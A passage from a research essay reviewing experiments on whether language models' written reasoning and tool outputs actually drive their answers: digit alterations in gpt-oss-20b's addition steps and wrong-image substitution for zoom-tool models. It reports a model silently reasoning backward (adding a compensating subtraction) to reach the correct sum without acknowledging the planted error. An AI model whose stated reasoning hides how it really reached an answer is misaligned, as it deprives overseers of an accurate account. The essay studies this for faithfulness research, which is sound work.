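Output substitution depends on a model treating a false output as it would a real one, and an experiment at Brown University suggests that models often don't. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b add two three-digit numbers in steps. For 111 + 435, it would add 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, and then 5. The researchers changed a digit in one of these steps, for example turning 511 into 611, and recorded whether the next result changed to match.

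When a number in the written working was altered, the next result matched the altered number only 39.3% of the time on average across the tested steps. Even when the model only had to copy the altered final sum, it gave the original sum about half the time. Taken alone, these results suggest that much of the written working played no part in producing the answer.

Kang and colleagues then examined how the false number affected the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens. They recorded attention patterns from runs without errors and forced the model to use them on a chain with an altered number. For the step they examined, the model used the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was not fixed. With patterns from other runs that contained errors, the rate was 14.7%, so forcing a pattern on the model does not by itself explain the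 increase. The model seems to have detected the false number and relied on it less, so it may use that step in an ordinary run even though it usually did not use the altered number.

When the researchers let the model write the rest of the chain, it usually corrected the error openly. In 23% of the 60 continuations they read, it reached the right answer without openly correcting the error. One altered chain began 252 + 175 = 252 + 500, and the model continued with − 325 to get back to 427. The only purpose of that subtraction is to reach the right sum, so the experiment itself seems to have produced backward reasoning.

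The same could happen with a program's output. A model that would normally have accepted 47 may see 53 instead, suspect a mistake, count by hand and answer 47. Its answer would then count as unchanged, although the model had not committed to it before seeing the output. If the problem is easy enough to solve by hand, the model could probably also have given 47 when stopped before the code, so the early-answer test would wrongly indicate commitment too. The combined test is therefore least reliable on easy problems, where the prose experiments suggest that early commitment is most common.

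Reading the text after the false output would reveal some of these recalculations. Researchers could also change the program and the output together. If the loop stops at 90, the correct output is 42, so the code and output agree. The model may still notice that the program no longer fits the question, but checking the output against the code won't reveal the change. Kang and colleagues studied only addition that the model could probably do without written steps, and it is still unclear how often models detect a false output on harder problems.

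### The closest published experiment

No paper seems to report both tests on programs that models write to solve a problem. Zhao and colleagues measured models' answers before and after calls to Python and Wikipedia, but the models received the tools' real results. The closest equivalent is research on systems that zoom in on parts of an image.

For *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) read models' preferred answers to multiple-choice questions at three points: before a call to the zoom tool, after the part of the image that the model had asked for, and after a part of the same size from elsewhere in the image. At each point they calculated the lead of the correct option, which is its probability minus that of the strongest wrong option. On V*, a set of questions about small details in images, the average results per call were:

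| Model | Change in lead, requested part | Change in lead, wrong part | Difference | Calls with a lead already above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 37% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 64% |

DeepEyes became much more confident in the correct answer even when it saw the wrong part of the image. Without the substitution, the experimenters would have attributed the whole 0.41 to the picture. An early-answer test before and after a program's output could mislead in the same way, because running code might raise a model's confidence regardless of what the code prints.

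Qwen3-VL-8B made most of its zoom calls when it already strongly favoured the correct answer, and on those calls the requested part of the image made almost no difference. On the other calls, the requested part increased the correct answer's lead by 0.55 more than the wrong part did, so the model did use what it zoomed in on when it was unsure.

Wang and colleagues then labelled a whole attempt "calling without looking" if the lead was above 0.95 before the first call, or if no part of the image made a noticeable difference. The share of attempts with this label ranged from 34.6% for Mini-o3 to 72.8% for DeepEyes. In about 58% of these attempts, the model's reasoning before the call had already settled on its final answer. The same was true of about 28% of attempts in which the model used the tool effectively.

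Of the six models in the study, only Thyme writes code to edit the image, and Wang and colleagues gave it a simpler test. They replaced every result of its code with a wrong part of the image and compared accuracy, without reading Thyme's answer beforehand. Accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points on each of the five sets of questions. Thyme may have ignored the results, but accuracy would also stay about the same if similar numbers of answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Thyme may also have run code on few of the questions, as it did in Guo and colleagues' test on MathVista.

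The same substitution lowered Mini-o3's accuracy on V* from 87.8% to 23.6%, partly because the model ran out of calls. It often detected that the wrong pictures didn't match its request and requested them again, and 84.8% of its attempts reached the call limit. When the researchers made models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but remained well below normal. In an equivalent test on programs, a model might respond to a false output by running its code again, so the experimenter would have to decide in advance whether the second run also returns the false value.
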